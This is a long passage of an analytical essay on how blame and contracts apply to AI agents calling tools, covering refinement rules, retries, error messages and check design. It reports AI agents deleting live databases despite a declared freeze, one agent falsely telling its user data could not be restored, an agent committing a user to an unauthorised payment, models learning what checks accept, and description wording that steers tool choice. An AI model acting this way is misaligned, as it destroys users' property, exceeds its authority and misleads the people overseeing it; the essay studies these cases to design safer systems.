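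An incident in July 2025 largely followed this pattern. An agent from Replit, whose platform builds software from plain-language requests, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software companies. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. In contract terms, the freeze was a precondition stated only in the prompt.

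Fortune (2025) reported that the agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". The agent also falsely told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, so its account of events was poor evidence. SaaStr asked "Our fault?" about its own failure to realise that testing and live use shared one database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and, according to NDTV, offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation.

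Replit then changed the platform around the model, announcing separate databases for development and live use, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation as a beta feature. Replit (2025) also gave the agent access to the company's documentation, which might have prevented the false statement about recovery. SaaStr noted that none of this truly enforces a freeze. Replit acted on the second and third jobs of blame (repair and responsibility) without anyone having to establish why the model issued the command.

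"The deployer" can be more than one company. In a later incident, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a supplier of car rental software, in nine seconds. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent had production-level access to the systems of Railway, the startup's cloud provider. PocketOS's founder spoke of "systemic failures". PocketOS, Cursor, Railway and Anthropic, which makes the model, each controlled something that might have prevented the loss.

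### What tort law would look at

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes dividing liability according to who controlled the harmful step. In one example, a user asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The user couldn't pay that and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

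The user set the goal, and the agent chose how to reach it. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, where the client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. If the system let the agent commit the user to payments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation, liability may fall on the developer, the tool provider or the deployer. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to pay would share that liability.

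Yao applies the doctrine of frolic and detour to an agent that pursues an aim nobody gave it. Under this doctrine, an employer is not liable for an employee who abandons the job for private business, but is still liable if the employee deviates only slightly. By analogy, the user stops being liable when the agent leaves the task altogether, and the developer becomes liable for a defective product.

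The analogies to human contractors and employees don't explain why a developer should be liable. The injured person can sue the contractor or the employee, but neither doctrine by itself makes whoever trained them liable. Yao argues that the developer is liable for the design because it built a system able to take such steps without a safeguard. Courts may or may not accept this argument. California's AB 316 already bars those who developed, modified or used an AI system from offering its autonomy as a standalone defence, but it has no rule for dividing the loss among them.

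Yao would also require confirmation before any action that is irreversible, financially significant or legally binding, or that affects third parties. The developer or deployer would have to keep a tamper-evident log, and gaps could count against whichever party controlled the log. A record of each precondition, the values tested and any approval would be useful evidence under this proposal.

### Promises and the limits of foresight

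*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) also places responsibility on the deployer, but by a different argument. Burgess's promise theory begins with the rule that "no agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent other than itself", where "agent" includes people, programs and companies. The shop therefore can't promise that the model will request a proper amount, only what its own code will do with the request.

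This leads to what Burgess calls the Downstream Principle, that whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it. The model is responsible for how it responds to the prompt, the harness for acting on the model's reply, and the tool for allowing the request. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. For the $60 call, the principle almost reverses Meyer's rule, which blames the sender of a bad argument rather than the receiver that acts on it.

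The principle fits tools that validate their own inputs, but it sets no clear point where responsibility stops moving downstream. The end user is further downstream than the tool, and Burgess gives the user final responsibility for deciding to use the service. Terms and conditions may shift more of the risk to the user. A customer who never saw the harness could hardly have prevented the refund error, so the principle needs to account for who had the power to refuse.

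Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some systems no division of responsibility among individuals can be satisfactory. They require four things of any division:

- Only those who causally affected the outcome bear responsibility.
- Nobody's share exceeds the probability that they could have assigned to the outcome when they acted.
- At least one share is more than trivial.
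- The shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns loops in which people and AI agents respond to one another. Each AI agent gets two scores from 0 to 1, one for how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and one for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the smallest product of the two scores in the loop, and n the number of members in the smallest such loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. Then:

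```
each share            ≤ 1 - Λ
all n shares together ≤ n × (1 - Λ)
the shares equal 1 only if  Λ ≤ 1 - 1/n
```

With three members and Λ = 0.7, each member's share can be at most 0.3. The shares then total at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility is assigned to no one. The theorem does not cover a one-way chain in which the model proposes, a clerk decides and the tool pays. If the model revises its proposal in response to the clerk, the two form a loop and the threshold is 0.5.

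The proof also assumes that each AI agent's behaviour mixes a human-aligned policy with an autonomous one, that an agent can foresee an outcome if and only if it affects that outcome, and that the loop settles into a single equilibrium. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the results on 3,000 randomly generated systems and describe this check as a test of internal consistency.

The cap on shares is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose a shop knows that 1% of its refunds will be wrong and could prevent them cheaply. Under the cap, it bears at most 1% of the responsibility for a wrong refund, far less than most people would assign to a negligent shop. The cap also undermines the claim that a fair division always exists below the threshold, because the proof assumes that the foresight probabilities add up to at least 100%. If a clerk and a model each have a foresight probability of 1%, the total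 is only 2%.

The theorem also covers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects, so it does not apply when a developer outside the loop made the loss possible by not setting a spending cap. It therefore shows that one way of dividing responsibility can fail, not that nobody can be responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves suggest assigning responsibility to groups, and courts already hold several defendants jointly liable for one harm.

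### What blame at the tool boundary still settles

The simple fault rule is still useful, because the recorded call can be replayed exactly even though the model might not repeat its mistake. With the same totals, the call fails the same clause every time, so anyone can verify that the tool correctly rejected it. If the tool had made the payment, the same record would show that its check was missing or broken. The shop and its payment supplier can settle that dispute without knowing what happened inside the model.

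The verdict "client" should then cover everything upstream of the tool, including the harness if it is supposed to check the model's message. Contracts at earlier boundaries can further narrow the search for the fault. They could require the lookup to return the time it read the totals, and the harness to reject a reading more than a few seconds old. A stale balance would then break a contract before the model wrote anything. ContrAgent similarly gives separate verdicts on the agent and its environment.

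The Replit deletion also seems easier to explain at the boundary, where the platform let a destructive command reach a live database. The missing check was Replit's responsibility, and its chief executive accepted fault. Local blame and deployer responsibility will often fall on the same party, because deployers own most of the boundaries.

Every check can pass even when the model makes a mistake, such as confusing orders A-17 and A-71. No one is then at fault under local blame, yet the shop has paid the wrong refund. Checks can miss coordination failures in the same way. Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *VerifyMAS* that some errors, such as inconsistencies between distant steps, are visible only in the whole run, and that methods that start with one agent's record tend to miss them.

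### An experiment with prompts, schemas and checks

Researchers could test the value of local blame with a version of the rational programmer experiment. They would build a refund system and plant one or two of the five causes in it. An algorithm would receive some information about a failure and choose a prepared repair: a clearer prompt, a fuller description or schema, a fresh lookup, or a check in the harness.

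Four versions of the algorithm would be worth comparing. The first would receive only the clause that failed at the tool, with its values. The second would also receive the results of contracts at earlier handoffs. The third would receive a diagnosis of the whole run, like the one BLADE provides. The fourth would use no information about the failure and always add the same check in the harness.

Because the model's output varies between runs, one successful rerun wouldn't show that a repair had worked. Detecting a fall in bad requests from 5% to 1%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, takes about 280 runs before the repair and 280 after. The researchers should count both bad requests and valid refunds completed, and repeat the test with new customers, new injected emails and a second model.

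If contracts at the handoffs led to the right repair more often than a diagnosis of the whole run, developers would have good reason to write more contracts. If the algorithm that always adds a check completed as many valid refunds as the others, finding the cause would matter much less than researchers who study attribution assume. Either result would show which party could have prevented a loss at the lowest cost. A court or the parties to a supplier agreement could consider that when deciding who pays, though it wouldn't settle the question.

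## When a contract may be weakened, and what is lost

If a model's calls keep failing a check, a developer may relax the check. Weakening a precondition requires less of the client, while weakening a postcondition requires less of the supplier. Hoare's rule of consequence determines which of these changes is safe for existing callers.

### What a replacement may change

Suppose a program relies on `{P} old {Q}`, and its programmer wants to use a new routine for which `{P'} new {Q'}` is true. The rule of consequence gives `{P} new {Q}` if two implications hold:

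```
P  implies P'     the new routine accepts every call the old one accepted
Q' implies Q      the new routine keeps every promise the old one made
```

A replacement for a tool may weaken the precondition and strengthen the postcondition, but never the reverse. A replacement that obeys this rule is called a refinement. If a new `issue_refund` also accepts unapproved orders for up to $10 and sends a confirmation, every program that used the old version still works. A version that pays at most $25 per call is not a refinement, because a previously valid call for $40 now fails.

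A weaker precondition gives the supplier more work, since the routine must also meet its postcondition for the extra calls. Deleting the line that tests the amount isn't enough, because the routine may handle those calls incorrectly.

Eiffel builds the rule into inheritance, through which a subclass takes over the routines of another class and may rewrite them. The new clauses have their own keywords:

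```
issue_refund (amount: INTEGER)
    require else
        small: amount > 0 and amount <= 10 and amount <= paid - refunded
    do
        ...
    ensure then
        told: confirmation_sent
    end
```

Eiffel joins the `require else` clause to the inherited precondition P with "or", and the `ensure then` clause to the inherited postcondition Q with "and". P always implies "P or anything", and "Q and anything" always implies Q, so the combined contract refines the inherited one whatever the author writes.

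*A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) turned the rule into a general definition of subtyping, which requires that anything provable about objects of a type also be true of objects of its subtypes. Matching argument types are not enough to guarantee this. A stack and a queue can both have `put` and `get` operations of the same types, but a program that expects `get` to return the newest item will fail if it receives a queue. JSON Schema has the same limitation, since a version of `issue_refund` that reads amounts in cents can have the same schema as one that reads them in dollars.

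Liskov and Wing also cover operations that the subtype adds. If two users share an object, one can call a new operation and the other will see its effects. Liskov and Wing therefore have each type state constraints on how an object may change over time, and every subtype must preserve them. For example, a container's capacity might never change. In the shop, the constraint might be that `refunded` never falls. Adding a `cancel_refund` tool would break that constraint even if `issue_refund` stayed the same, and an accounting program that relied on the constraint could then go wrong without ever calling the new tool.

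### When "or" hides a mistake

Joining preconditions with "or" can produce a valid refinement that the author did not intend. *Behavioral Contracts and Behavioral Subtyping* (Findler, Latendresse and Felleisen, 2001) reported that no existing contract checker correctly assigned blame when a subclass broke the refinement rule. Findler's doctoral thesis, *Behavioral Software Contracts* (2002), shows what goes wrong.

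In the thesis's example, a `Console` at a petrol station displays messages of fewer than four characters. A subclass, `PrefixedConsole`, puts a three-character prefix before each message, so its precondition requires the message to leave room for the prefix, which only an empty message does. The refinement rule forbids this precondition because it is stricter than the inherited one.

Findler sent the message "abc" to a `PrefixedConsole` using iContract, a checker for Java that joins preconditions with "or". The message satisfied the inherited precondition, so iContract accepted it. `PrefixedConsole` then added its prefix and passed six characters to the original display routine, where the precondition failed. iContract blamed that inner call, which would lead a programmer to the display code. But the mistake was declaring that a `PrefixedConsole` can stand in for any `Console`.

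Findler's remedy is to test the clauses as their authors wrote them, and to add a third kind of failure, the hierarchy error. For a client that believes it has an ordinary `Console`, the verdicts are:

| `Console` precondition | `PrefixedConsole` precondition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | The call runs |
| True | False | Hierarchy error, the fault of the subclass's author |
| False | True or false | Precondition error, the fault of the caller |

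Blame depends on which contract the client had. A client that has the `PrefixedConsole` contract must meet its stricter clause, so sending "abc" is then the client's fault.

In Eiffel, the keywords `require else` at least signal that the clause can only widen the precondition. If an author overlooks this and writes `require else amount <= 25` to cap refunds at $25, the routine still accepts a $40 refund on an approved order, and now also accepts a refund of minus $20 on an unapproved one.

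New versions of tools raise the same question of fault. If the shop caps `issue_refund` at $25 while a harness still shows the model the old description, a call for $40 fails. The supplier is at fault, as with a vague description, and could have avoided the problem by giving the capped version a new name.

### Five ways to relax a check

A harness can respond to a failed check in several ways that let more requests succeed.

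| Response | Refund example | What it weakens | Who takes on the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalise the argument | Read "$42.00" as 42 | The rule that the amount is a number | The harness, which must preserve the meaning |
| Fill in a default | Read a missing amount as a full refund | The rule that the client states the amount | Whoever chose the default |
| Return the error and let the model retry | Ask again after "sixty" | Any check that sometimes passes bad results | Whoever wrote the check |
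| Move the rule from code to the prompt | Describe the limit but stop testing it | The enforced precondition | The model |
| Let the call through | Log the $60 request and pay it | The whole precondition | Whoever bears the loss |

Reading "$42.00" as 42 is harmless in a shop that sells only in dollars, because the text has one meaning and the tool still checks the number against the limit. The harness should reject "1.500" because it means one and a half to an American and fifteen hundred to a German.

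Some software normalises freely. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) describes BAML, whose parser reads a model's output "generously" and uses the schema to correct errors. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) suggests matching names by similarity, so that a request for `employees` finds a field called `employee_counts`. That guess is reasonable for a question about a company's staff, but a harness that matched order numbers by similarity might change a mistyped A-77 to A-17 and refund the wrong customer.

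Correcting the form of a call also does little to correct its content. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcing a schema raised the share of Qwen3-8B's calls that were validly formatted from 84.5% to 100%, but the share that were correct rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Two other models already wrote valid calls and gained nothing.

Reading a missing amount as a full refund is much riskier than reading "$42.00" as 42. A customer who complains about one broken cup would get back the price of the whole set. The shop could describe this default in the contract, but a model that left out the amount by mistake would still trigger a full refund. Requiring an explicit value such as "all" for full refunds prevents this. A default of "not given" for a missing reason is safe as long as no decision depends on the reason.

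Moving the limit into the prompt returns the obligation to the model, which may not meet it. Letting the call through leaves nobody with the obligation, as in the fail-open checks that the call-site study found in 30 systems. Letting calls through does make sense while a new rule is on trial. The shop could log violations for a week to see how many legitimate refunds the rule would block, as long as the older checks stay in force.

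### How retries weaken an imperfect check

Retries make a bad result more likely to get through if the check sometimes makes mistakes, even though each new result has to pass the same check. Suppose a second model judges whether the reason for a refund matches the complaint, and it passes 2% of bad results. The chance that at least one of five independent bad results passes is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Retries don't add this risk to the refund limit, because a program compares two numbers and rejects every excessive amount.

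Usually some attempts are correct, and *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for this case when attempts are independent. Let a be the probability that an attempt is correct and passes, and b the probability that it is wrong and passes. A harness that retries until something passes makes 1 / (a + b) attempts on average and accepts a wrong result with probability b / (a + b). The table gives the chance of accepting a wrong result if the check passes every correct result and 2% of wrong ones.

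| How often the model is right | One attempt | Up to five attempts | Until something passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.3% | 66% |
| Never | 2.0% | 9.6% | 100% |

Retries do the most damage on requests the model can't handle, which are also the ones that get the most retries. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) observed this with models that write code. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the harder ones that remained, programs that passed the tests were more likely to contain bugs. When the analysis included a penalty for such programs, the benefit of further attempts shrank and eventually became negative. The models are old, but the same reasoning applies to any model that receives some requests beyond its ability.

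Capping the number of attempts limits the harm done when a check passes wrong results. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that with N attempts, these errors reduce the success rate by at most N times the rate at which the check passes wrong results. With five attempts and a 2% rate, the loss is at most ten percentage points.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that checking one result several times has a different effect. If three independent checks each pass 2% of bad results, a majority vote passes only about 0.12%. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* says that repeated verdicts on the same result are not independent. A judge that misses a mix-up between orders A-17 and A-71 will probably miss it again.

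The formula for retries also assumes that attempts are independent, which is no longer true once the model sees an error message. A model told that only $50 is left can change its request from $60 to $50 and pass the check, even if the shop owes the customer $15 for a cup. The model has learned from the message what the check accepts, which may not be what the customer should get.

### What models do with an error message

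The benefit of a retry depends on what the model learns from the failure. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, changed tool interfaces by adding outdated examples, renaming arguments and adding similar tools. They then tried four responses to the resulting calls. On 200 tasks, Qwen3.5-9B scored as follows:

| Response | Correct calls |
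|---|---|
| No second attempt | 59.0% |
| The same prompt again | 61.0% |
| A notice that the call was invalid, with a list of tools | 62.5% |
| The validation errors, then a repair restricted to the chosen tool | 79.5% |

Plain retry is a weak baseline because the experiment ran the model at temperature zero, where it gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt. The full repair also restricted the choice of tool and allowed longer output, so the error text may not explain the whole gain. In the main run on these tasks, 73 of the 84 wrong calls failed validation. The other 11 passed, so they received no repair. With GPT-4o-mini, repair raised accuracy only from 84.0% to 86.0%, which could be chance.

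Another experiment found that the wording of an error message often matters little. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested five models on seven kinds of failure. When the fault was in the agent's own call, such as a wrong unit or a missing field, the recovery rate stayed within four percentage points of the rate after a generic notice. Models can presumably often identify the fault in a call once they are told it failed, whereas plain retry in the other experiment gave the model no sign that anything had failed.

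The wording of the error message did matter when the agent lacked permission. When the message gave only the cause, agents ended their turn without fixing the problem in at least 89% of trials. Naming the login tool raised recovery to 53%, compared with 28% for a general request to re-authorize. Some messages told the reader to run a terminal command, and removing that advice raised recovery by 37.5 percentage points. So if `issue_refund` rejects an unapproved order, the error should name the tool that requests approval.

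Whether an agent should repeat a call or change it depends on the fault. *Agent-Diff* (2026) analysed 4,032 runs of nine models on business software. Looking up the correct value predicted success for eight of the models, and repeating the same call predicted failure for eight. These are correlations, and hard tasks may cause both repetition and failure. The same caution applies to *When to Intervene?* (2026), where successful runs recovered from 71.9% of their errors on average and unsuccessful runs from 37.8%.

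Repeating the call is often the right response to a temporary fault, but many models don't do it. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of such cases when the error stayed in the tool's message. The harness can handle temporary faults itself by resending calls that are harmless to repeat, so it needs to return only the errors that require a different call or a decision.

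### Should tools be strict or liberal?

Internet engineers have argued about leniency for decades. In his 1980 specification of TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, Jon Postel wrote that programs should be conservative in what they do and liberal in what they accept from others. This robustness principle helped programs work together even when their programmers had interpreted a specification differently.

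Martin Thomson and David Schinazi argue against having receivers quietly correct errors in RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (2023). The sender's programmers may never learn of the error. Other programs come to depend on the correction, and new receivers then have to accept the error too. Thomson and Schinazi would rather have engineers report faults, correct the software and keep the specification up to date.

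Strictness does less harm when the caller is a model. An old email program can't rewrite itself after a rejection, so its user suffers, but a model can often correct its call within seconds. This supports Thomson and Schinazi's position for any error that can't be corrected without guessing.

Their long-term argument applies less well. Rejecting a model's call doesn't change its weights, so it may make the same mistake in the next conversation. The error becomes less common only if someone reads the logs and improves the description, or the model's developer trains it differently. Leniency can still entrench errors in the systems around the model. If the shop's harness silently accepts "$42.00" for a year, the shop may discover the problem only when it moves to a payment company that rejects that format.

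For arguments with only one possible meaning, the shop can accept the call, log the correction and return the amount as 42. The customer doesn't have to wait, and the developers can still see the error.

### Why a refinement can change a model's calls

Refinement protects callers whose code stays the same. A model reads the tool's description before it writes a call, so even a valid refinement can change what it sends. Suppose the shop starts accepting refund orders of up to $10 without approval and says so in the description. Existing programs still ask for approval, but the model may stop asking for it on small refunds, or split a $30 refund into three $10 ones. Each call satisfies the new contract, yet the shop may pay refunds that a clerk would have refused.

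A tool's description can also affect whether a model uses it, even when the contract stays the same. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two identical tools for each of 258 requests, edited one tool's description, and presented each pair in both orders. When the edit added a sentence praising the tool and urging its use whenever possible, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. Rewriting the description in a professional tone had almost no effect, with 46.6% for the edited tool and 44.0% for the original across ten models. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 favoured the tool listed first, using it in 80.2% of cases and the other in 13.6%.

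Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, also found that neutral rewording has little effect on average. Across 21 models, typos and paraphrases, including paraphrased tool descriptions, lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points, while misleading information about tools lowered it by about 40. Models often chose a tool whose name suggested efficiency even though its description gave a higher cost.

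In a separate test by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, outdated examples in descriptions lowered scores by 1.3 points, and adding a similar tool lowered them by 4.7. The test of descriptions offered only one tool per task, so it couldn't show whether an edit would lead a model to choose a different tool.

Averages can also hide changes to individual calls. If a new description breaks five calls in a hundred and corrects five others, accuracy stays the same, but different customers get wrong refunds. After changing a description or adding a tool, the shop should run a stored set of requests several times and compare the calls request by request.

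Rewriting a tool's description can also help. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) has a model revise descriptions to state hidden requirements, which makes the client's obligations explicit without changing them. But as *AT-AT* (2026) notes, a new description can't make a tool return information that it leaves out. In that paper's airline tasks, refund eligibility depended on comparing two timestamps, and the agent responded differently once a tool returned the result of the comparison. A tool that returns more information has a stronger postcondition, which the refinement rule allows. Similarly, the shop's lookup could return the remaining $50, so that the model doesn't have to subtract.

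### Skipping a check and sharing the blame

Some checks are too slow to run every time. A binary search finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search, so checking that the whole list is sorted takes far longer than the search itself. Programmers may test a random part of the list instead, or switch contracts off in finished software.

Dimoulas, Findler and Felleisen (2013), in *Option Contracts*, show that such shortcuts can misplace blame. Suppose component A receives a value from B after a random test and passes it on to C, where a full check fails. An ordinary contract system blames A, although B broke its promise. With an option contract, the supplier lets the client decide whether to check. The client can do one of three things:

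- *Exercise* the option. The full check applies, and a supplier that breaks its promise gets the blame.
- *Waive* it. The client uses the value without a check, and nobody who receives this unprotected version can restore the contract.
- *Transfer* it. The client passes the value on unchecked, with the contract still attached. If a later client exercises the option and the supplier's promise fails, the system blames both the supplier and the component that passed the value on.

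The supplier can add a quick test that always runs. In one example, a routine for colouring program text passes ten tests with random lowercase letters but returns the wrong position for a square bracket. The bug appears only when a test uses the option.

Dimoulas and colleagues also tried option contracts in Typed Racket, whose developers usually left contracts off because they were slow. Over three months, many changes had broken the version with contracts. Option contracts with only basic checks would have caught these problems, and they slowed type checking by less than 15% on average.

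For tools, option contracts are best suited to promises that a supplier makes to a client. Suppose an outside bookkeeping service supplies the order totals, and confirming each total with the bank takes two seconds. The harness could pass on a total without confirming it and log the skipped check. If the total was wrong, the service and the company running the harness would share the blame. The model shouldn't make this choice, because it can't bear the consequences. Callers also shouldn't be able to waive the refund limit, because it protects the shop from them.

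### What would settle when leniency pays

A more lenient contract is worthwhile if the extra correct refunds save more money than the extra wrong ones lose. For the retry figures, suppose a correct automatic refund saves $5 of a clerk's time and a wrong one costs $40. If the model is right half the time, allowing five attempts instead of one adds about 45 correct refunds and 0.9 wrong ones per 100 requests, a gain of $226 against a loss of $36. If the model is right 1% of the time, the same change adds 3.7 correct refunds and 7.3 wrong ones, a gain of $19 against a loss of $294. The shop therefore needs separate figures for easy and hard requests.

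Researchers could compare these practices by sending the same requests through versions of a harness that differ in one practice at a time: strict rejection, normalising, defaults, retries with different caps, or a limit stated only in the prompt. People with access to the full conversation and the final database would judge every refund that went through, because the checks can't detect their own mistakes. Measuring a false-pass rate of about 2% to within one percentage point takes roughly 750 bad results, so the researchers would probably have to plant most of them.

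If normalising led to more correct refunds and no more wrong ones, the shop would have little reason to reject "$42.00". If most of the wrong refunds came from late attempts on hard requests, the shop should allow fewer retries and send those customers to a clerk.

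## Who writes the conditions, and whether they say what was meant

Every check on a refund depends on someone having written the right condition. Programmers have had notations for such conditions since the 1980s, and their habits suggest which ones tool developers will write and which they will leave out.

### What programmers write

In *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017), Meyer rejects the saying that real programmers don't write contracts. He cites a study by Chalin, which found that programmers do write them when they have a notation and a method. In *Contracts in Practice* (2012), Estler, Furia and colleagues followed 21 open-source projects in Eiffel, C# and Java through more than 7,700 revisions. In two thirds of the projects, at least a third of the routines had a precondition or postcondition.

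The developers studied were willing adopters of contracts. The researchers, who included Meyer, chose only projects that already used contracts, and supporters of formal specification had developed several of these projects. Of 44 Java projects that officially used a contract notation, only six had enough contracts and revisions to qualify.

Most of the contracts were simple. In the C# projects, 80% to 96% of preconditions included a check that some value wasn't null (missing). Preconditions and postconditions hardly ever included statements about every item in a collection. The keyword `old`, which the shop needs to state that `refunded` has grown, appeared in up to 39% of postconditions in some Eiffel projects, at most 3% in Java, and almost none in C#.

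Null checks are the most common kind of condition, and a tool's schema already covers them, because `required` in a JSON Schema does roughly the same thing. The schema doesn't cover the refund limit, which takes more thought to write.

Contracts also changed much less often than the code they described. When programmers changed a precondition, they added clauses slightly more often than they removed them. Adding a clause to a precondition breaks the refinement rule, but some of the new clauses may only have recorded what the routine had always required.

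### The assumption behind the Ariane 5 crash

*ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry, describes how the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4. One calculation in that software, which served no purpose after take-off, converted a number called the horizontal bias to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the guidance computers shut down.

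Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane*, blamed the reuse of a component without a precise specification. They proposed this precondition:

```
convert (horizontal_bias: INTEGER): INTEGER
    require
        horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

Contracts would probably have prevented the crash, they argued, mainly because any competent reviewers would have checked every call against the precondition.

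Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract: The lessons of Ariane"*, doubted that anyone would have written the condition limiting the number's size. The developers thought the number could not exceed the limit, and programmers tend to write conditions for events they consider possible. Reviewers would also have needed Ariane 5's trajectory to spot the problem, but the project's partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the software's requirements.

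Garlington, who worked on flight control software, also found two mistakes in the proposed precondition. The precondition applies to an integer, but the software failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the check would have come too late. It also has no lower limit, so it would let through a large negative number that would cause the same failure. The precondition was only an illustration in a short magazine column, but it shows that even experts with hindsight can get a one-line condition wrong.

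In the discussion that followed, Robert Dewar, an advocate of the language Ada, called the argument for Eiffel "entirely unconvincing". Jézéquel replied that contracts are neither sufficient nor necessary, but that it is necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it. Meyer wrote in a June 2000 newsgroup post that using Eiffel would not by itself have avoided the bug.

Garlington is right that the precondition might not have been written, but the developers had considered the overflow. They had examined seven conversions, protected four, and left three unprotected to save computing time. They had reasoned that the unprotected values would stay in range, which was sound for Ariane 4, but outside reviewers had little chance of finding that reasoning in the documentation. If developers had been required to state the condition that made each omitted check unnecessary, they would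 have written the missing precondition. Someone would still have had to compare it with the new trajectory. According to ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the inquiry recommended both identifying the code's implicit assumptions and checking them against the restrictions on how the equipment may be used.

Offering an existing routine to a model as a tool is also reuse. Suppose the cashier's screen lists only approved orders. The programmer of `issue_refund` may never have added a check for approval, because no cashier could select an unapproved order. A model that calls the routine directly can pass it an unapproved order, and neither the code nor the tool's description states that approval is required.

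### Inferring conditions from documents and traces

If people leave conditions out, software might be able to recover them. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, infer contracts in four steps:

1. Collect the evidence on each tool: its name, description and schema, and any documentation and traces. Each trace records what the agent had before and after a call.
2. Have a language model propose a contract, which lists the facts the tool requires, the facts it produces, a risk label and, optionally, a cost.
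3. Translate the proposed terms into a fixed vocabulary, and reject malformed contracts.
4. Use the contracts to decide which tools to show the agent at each step. A tool appears only if its required facts are available and it leads towards the goal.

Traces supply details that documentation leaves out. A calendar search might be documented as returning a list of events, while the next tool needs the identifier of one event. When Claude Opus 4.8 inferred the contracts from documentation, the filter showed the right next tool in 84.1% of 283 steps. With traces, it did so in every step.

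Babu and Iyer then ran four models on 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files.

| Tools shown at each step | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 77.5% | 26,172 |
| Five, chosen by keyword | 62.0% | 4,482 |
| One, chosen with hand-written contracts | 99.0% | 2,532 |
| One, chosen with inferred contracts | 98.0% | 2,528 |

The inferred contracts were almost as good as the hand-written ones, and the whole difference came from one older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both kinds of contract reduce token use by the same large amount, because the model is shown one tool instead of 100.

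The filter only decides which tools the model sees, so these results don't show that inferred contracts are good enough to block calls. All 100 tools were synthetic, their results were simulated, and the researchers had fixed the vocabulary in advance. The conditions record only whether a fact is available, so they could require an order number but not compare an amount with what is left to refund. The traces came mainly from successful runs of benchmark tasks. Babu and Iyer don't mention keeping any tasks separate for the final test, so the perfect score with traces may be partly due to overlap between the traced tasks and the test tasks. Risk labels inferred without traces were wrong about a third of the time, averaged over the models.

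Successful traces also can't show what a tool should refuse. If all 500 refunds in the shop's log were for approved orders, the tool may require approval, or perhaps nobody tried to refund an unapproved order. A log of rejected calls could show which is true. But if the tool wrongly accepts negative amounts, the log will show only that it accepts them, and a contract inferred from the log would preserve the bug.

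Conditions inferred from written rules can also be too broad, as with VIGIL's rule on calendar changes. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review inferred contracts, especially for tools that send, delete or share things.

### Checks that pass without testing anything

Reviewers can miss a faulty condition because every line looks correct. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe two such faults in the gates of their own bounded loops.

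A check is *vacuous* if it passes when the thing it should test is missing. One gate required a ledger's debits to equal its credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger satisfies both, so an agent could pass by deleting the accounts. The prompt forbade deleting rows, but no code enforced that.

Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It read a file of known law reports, searched the document for citations to those reports, and verified each one it found. The search missed any invented citation to a report that wasn't in the file, so the gate found nothing wrong. The researchers' software tests had the same fault. A security test meant to check that no tool accepted a file path still passed when they had switched off every tool.

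The remedy is to check that something exists before testing its properties. The ledger gate now has a list of the original transactions and fails if any are missing. In the shop, a check that every refund in today's log is within its limit should fail if the log is empty because the database query went wrong.

A check is *self-attested* if the value it tests comes from the party being checked. Bhardwaj and colleagues required every passing verdict to include a reason, but their code relied on the reason object's own report of whether it was empty. A gate could return an object that contained no text but reported that it did. Similarly, a refund tool that takes `approved: true` from the model's message tests only what the model wrote. Requiring the field to be present doesn't help, because the model already supplies it. The tool has to read the approval from the shop's database, which the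 model can't change.

### How many checks were faulty

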